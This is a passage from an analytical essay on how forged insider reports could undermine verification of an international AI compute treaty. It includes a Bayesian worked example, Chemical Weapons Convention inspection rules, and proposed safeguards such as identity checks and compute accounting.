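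The fakes that were exposed fastest made claims that a specific person or organization could immediately confirm or deny. ANZ knew whether it had withdrawn a loan, and the guests in Qatar knew whether the emir had given a speech. Swiss banks also knew whether the Renault executives had accounts, but Renault did not ask the executives for permission to check.

In most of the nine cases, the report went straight to the press or the public. The Zinoviev letter and the Renault accounts began in confidential channels, which a treaty would use for most reports, and in both cases the recipients acted before the accused had a fair chance to answer. Confidentiality protects a real source, but it also keeps a report away from the people best able to disprove it.

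Lasting harm usually came from a step that was hard to reverse, such as selling shares or dismissing someone. Kerry's negotiators took no such step over Lavizan-3 and kept talking. In the Qatar case, exposing the fake quickly did not help, because the neighbouring governments already wanted to break with Qatar.

### How planted reports weaken true ones

Fakes also damage true reports. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a given site is breaking the treaty. Insiders report 60 per cent of real violations, but they also report 2 per cent of compliant sites, through mistakes or the occasional lie.

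Of 1,000 such sites, 100 violate the treaty and 900 comply. Insiders report 60 of the violators and 18 of the compliant sites. So 60 of the 78 reports are correct, and a report raises the probability of a violation from 10 per cent to about 77 per cent.

Suppose a spoiler then plants reports about 30 per cent of the sites without knowing which are in violation. The spoiler accuses 12 of the 40 violators that had no report against them, which raises the number of reported violators to 72. But the spoiler also accuses about 265 of the 882 compliant sites that nobody had reported, which raises the number of reported compliant sites to 283. Of the 355 sites now reported, 72, or about 20 per cent, are in violation.

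The same calculation in odds shows where the loss comes from:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of a report if there is a violation ÷ chance of a report if there is none)

The odds before the report are 1 to 9. Without the spoiler, the fraction is 0.60 ÷ 0.02, or 30. With the spoiler, it is 0.72 ÷ 0.314, or about 2.3. The top number rises by only a fifth, while the bottom one becomes almost 16 times larger. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply this point to scientific results produced with generative AI. They argue that the weight of a convincing result depends mostly on how often an equally convincing one would turn up if the claim were false, and that AI tools make such results easy to produce.

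The 60 honest insiders in the example took the same risks and sent the same evidence as before the spoiler arrived. If the verifier asks for an inspection only when a violation is more likely than not, it would have acted on all 60 reports then, but now it acts on none. The spoiler can let real violations continue by reducing trust in reports generally, even if nobody believes a particular fake.

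A site with no report against it has about a 4 per cent chance of being in violation, with or without the spoiler, because the planted reports fall equally on guilty and innocent sites.

The figure of 60 per cent is generous for small sites because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes, they employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If insiders reported only 20 per cent of violations, a report would raise the probability to about 53 per cent without the spoiler. With a spoiler, it would raise the probability to only about 13 per cent, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from it.

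A check that the faker cannot pass solves most of this problem. Suppose that genuine insiders, including those who are honestly mistaken, pass it 80 per cent of the time and the faker never does. Then 48 violators and about 14 compliant sites have a report that passed, so a site with such a report again has a 77 per cent chance of being in violation. The check also rejects 12 true reports. The verifier should not treat a failure as proof of innocence, because a site whose only reports failed still has about an 8 per cent chance of being in violation, close to its chance before any report.

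The check has to be very good, because if one planted report in ten passes it, a report that passes raises the probability of a violation to only about 55 per cent.

Extra reports help only if they come from separate sources. Without a spoiler, two independent reports about one site would raise the probability to about 99 per cent. If the second only repeats the first, as the later news stories about Whitehaven did, the probability stays at 77 per cent.

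Kamitani and Shirakawa show how much the choice of check matters with an example from research that uses AI and recordings of brain activity to reconstruct the pictures a person was looking at. In their illustration, a real reconstruction looks realistic 95 per cent of the time and a spurious one 90 per cent of the time, so realism is nearly worthless as evidence. If the test is to pick the right picture out of 100, a real reconstruction might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one 1 per cent. A verifier who asks whether a report reads like an engineer's work is testing for realism, whereas asking for a fact that only someone in the building could know is much closer to the second test.

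Kamitani and Shirakawa also recommend measuring how often fakes succeed by running cases known to be false through the whole procedure. A treaty body could have some of its staff write false reports about sites it knows to be clean and count how many lead to a request for inspection. The count would apply only to the kinds of fakes the staff had written, and a foreign intelligence service might write better ones.

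### The rule against abusive requests

A planted report does more damage once a government uses it to demand an inspection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has applied since 1997, contains a rule against abusive requests. Scher and colleagues left this rule out of their draft AI treaty.

Any member state may request an inspection of any site in another member state. It must give the information behind its suspicion and "refrain from unfounded inspection requests". It sends the request to the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council and, at the same time, to the director-general, who checks that it is complete. The director-general must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

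The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so if both have seats on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection go ahead by declining to stop it. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates, so if it does nothing, it in effect approves the request.

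The draft AI treaty has the opposite default. Its Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the accused state may sit on the Council. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), a former OPCW official cites the explanation that the convention's voting rules were chosen because possible violations need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule would make easy to block. The convention's default makes it easier for a false accusation to start an inspection, but it also means an innocent state isn't tempted to cast a veto that would make it look guilty.

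After an inspection, the report goes to every member state. The Council then reviews whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must "examine whether" the accuser should bear any of the cost, but it does not have to charge the accuser. The article does not define abuse. Few governments would mind the expense, but all the other members would learn of a finding of abuse, which would make the accuser's next accusation harder to believe.

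Nobody knows how well this works, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Trapp reported that in 2019, and it was still true in February 2026, according to Stricker's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Stricker thinks states have held back mainly because the accused state might refuse access or retaliate by demanding inspections of the accuser. Trapp adds that a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure itself.

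The absence of abusive requests doesn't show that the rule works, because states have made no honest requests either, despite having serious grounds for some. When new reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the director-general set up a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's consent. Member states had not negotiated the mission's terms, so it depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and its critics could more easily accuse it of bias. Fear of retaliation probably deters careful accusers at least as much as reckless ones, since a state that only wants to make trouble can do so more easily in the press.

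The possibility of inspections can also keep a state out of a treaty. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has never ratified it. Stricker lists several reasons, including the risk that another member would demand a challenge inspection at Israel's nuclear facilities, whose purpose Israel does not discuss. Governments with secret military data centres might have the same worry about an AI treaty.

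A rule on abusive inspection requests would cover a government that invents its own evidence, as the Emirati government may have done against Qatar, but not one that believes someone else's forgery. If exiles deceived a ministry into requesting an inspection in good faith, the ministry would not have broken the rule, and the exiles are not parties to the treaty.

### Checking who is reporting

An AI treaty would also need rules for reports of violations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included challenge inspections and five included whistleblower protection. Beri and Baker write that a whistleblower programme has to both attract tips and process them. Most rules that make false tips easier to process also discourage true ones.

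An identity check requires the sender to give a name, which a few of the verifier's staff confirm without telling the employer. It would stop most outsiders, including the person who sent a fake Uber badge to a reporter, the writers who posed as mothers, and any group of exiles that invented an insider. It would also make it harder to flood the verifier with false reports, because every message would need a different real employee. It would not stop Nickolas Sharp, who really worked at Ubiquiti, or an engineer whom a competitor had paid to lie.

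The verifier cannot simply ask the accused company whether it employs the sender. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty body could monitor the employment of researchers who have worked on restricted topics. Its staff could then look up a name without alerting anybody. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, a manageable number. This monitoring would not cover the electricians and technicians who run data centres, who may be the most likely to notice an undeclared hall.

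The verifier could check whether a source works at a declared site by asking about details its inspectors noted on routine visits, such as which lift was out of order last week. Asking new questions each time would make answers harder to prepare, even for someone who had once bought an engineer's notes. Inspectors would not have visited an undeclared site, so the verifier would have nothing to compare the answers with.

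An identity check deters honest reporters who would go to prison if their names leaked. Under the draft treaty their fear would be reasonable, because the treaty body must share everything with Washington and Beijing. Few of them would agree to a check unless the treaty exempted their names from that duty.

The verifier could still use reports from people who refuse to give a name. An anonymous report might justify checking satellite pictures or electricity records, and an inspection could wait until one of those supported the report.

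### Penalties for lying

A penalty deters people whom a court can find and who have something to lose. It would matter to a company, which has assets and government contracts, and to anyone who sells information under a real name. The reward model described with the Renault case shows that the penalty has to grow with the reward. A penalty would probably not have stopped Sharp, who already faced prison for the theft, or an activist who was willing to be convicted, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to fear one.

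Penalties also frighten honest people who are unsure. A technician who has seen crates arrive at night and heard a colleague mention a secret project might be right to suspect a violation but unable to prove it. If national courts decided what counts as a lie, an accused government could veto the inspection, point out that nobody had confirmed the report, and prosecute the technician for making it.

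A narrower offence would be safer. The treaty could punish only people whom the verifier has found to have forged evidence or lied about who they are or what they saw. Someone who drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence would not be punished. Sharp's story about an unknown hacker would be an offence under this rule. The anonymous essay about Huawei's laboratory would not be, even if its allegation were wrong, provided that its author does work there and did hear the allegation from colleagues.

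Governments may care more about losing a right than about paying a bill. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office because it had used chemical weapons and had not fully dismantled its programme. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a state's right to request inspections if that state had planted a fake report. The other members would need strong evidence of who planted it. In the Qatari case, American officials were still unsure after seven weeks whether the UAE had done the hacking itself.

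### Corroboration before publication

Some fakers need publicity. A trader has to move a share price, an activist wants attention for a cause, and a company may want its competitor's customers to hear that inspectors are interested. A treaty could bar the verifier and member governments from naming an accused company or announcing a suspicion until a second, independent source supported the accusation. Such a rule would have prevented the Foreign Office's 1924 protest, which made the Zinoviev letter look official.

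The rule would not bind newspapers. A faker could call a journalist, who would then ask the verifier whether it had received the same report. The verifier would need to give the same answer whether the report was true or false, because if it issued denials in some cases, refusing to comment in others would look like confirmation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's silence about the files from Tehran avoided this problem.

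Corroboration is easiest at a declared data centre, where the accuser does not control the records. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting. If the verifier knows how many chips a company has and that they run almost continuously, the company must explain all those hours with declared jobs. A secret training run on the same chips would leave hours that no declared job explained. The verifier could also take random pairs of saved copies of a model, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result matches. An innocent company could use these checks to clear itself even if someone had forged a convincing log. Baker and colleagues say researchers have done only limited experiments on catching fake training records.

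Claims about undeclared sites are much harder to check. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to evidence cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. They add that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. With that many chips missing, a faker's story about a hidden cluster of 1,000 would be possible.

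A rule that requires a second source would be hardest on someone who is the only witness. By the draft treaty's figures, 1,000 chips could reach the training limit in about twelve days, and a second insider might take longer than that to come forward. The rule should therefore restrict only public statements, so that the verifier can start checking after the first report. A witness who fears arrest may also feel safer once the case is public, and might go to the press first, where no treaty rule would protect the accused.

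### Using up twenty inspections

The draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would protect a company whose competitor wanted inspectors in its building every month. But a spoiler could use up those inspections with false reports.

Suppose one country has 100 suspected sites, ten of them in violation, with the same figures as in the earlier example. Without a spoiler, the verifier receives about eight reports in a year. It inspects all eight sites, finds six of the ten violators and has 12 inspections left.

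A spoiler who plants reports about 30 of the 100 sites raises the number of reported sites to about 35. If the reports arrive evenly through the year and the Council approves each one on arrival, inspectors make their twentieth and last visit of the year in late July. By then they have found about four violators and searched about 16 innocent sites, and any later reports have to wait until January. A spoiler could accuse all 100 sites by sending 100 emails. Inspectors would then have to choose sites at random, and they would find two violators.

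With the check that 80 per cent of genuine insiders pass and the spoiler always fails, about six reports would pass, and inspecting those sites would uncover about five violators. The Council could spend the remaining 14 inspections on reports that had failed and would find one more violator on average, bringing the total close to the six it found before the spoiler appeared.

The United States and China would probably refuse many of these requests. That would save inspections, but each refusal would look suspicious. A government hiding a violation could also plant reports about its own clean sites and welcome inspectors to every one. It would look cooperative, and by late summer nobody could demand an inspection of the site where the violation was taking place.

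Giving each requesting state its own small number of inspections would limit the waste, because a gullible or dishonest government could use up only its own. But a state with unusually good intelligence might run out while it still had true reports to act on. The Council could also keep a few inspections back for the last months of the year. Otherwise, an insider who learned of a violation in November might risk prison for a report that nobody could follow up until January.

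Inspections that the accused state asks for should not count towards the limit. For a state accused of having a hall that does not exist, an inspection is the quickest way to disprove the claim, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member ask the Council to help clear up a suspicion about itself. A company falsely accused by a competitor needs a different option, because the inspection itself is most of the harm. The convention allows an inspected state to protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty, and to propose ways of proving its compliance other than full access. At a data centre, the company might offer its chip records and electricity bills first, and let inspectors in only if those did not settle the matter.
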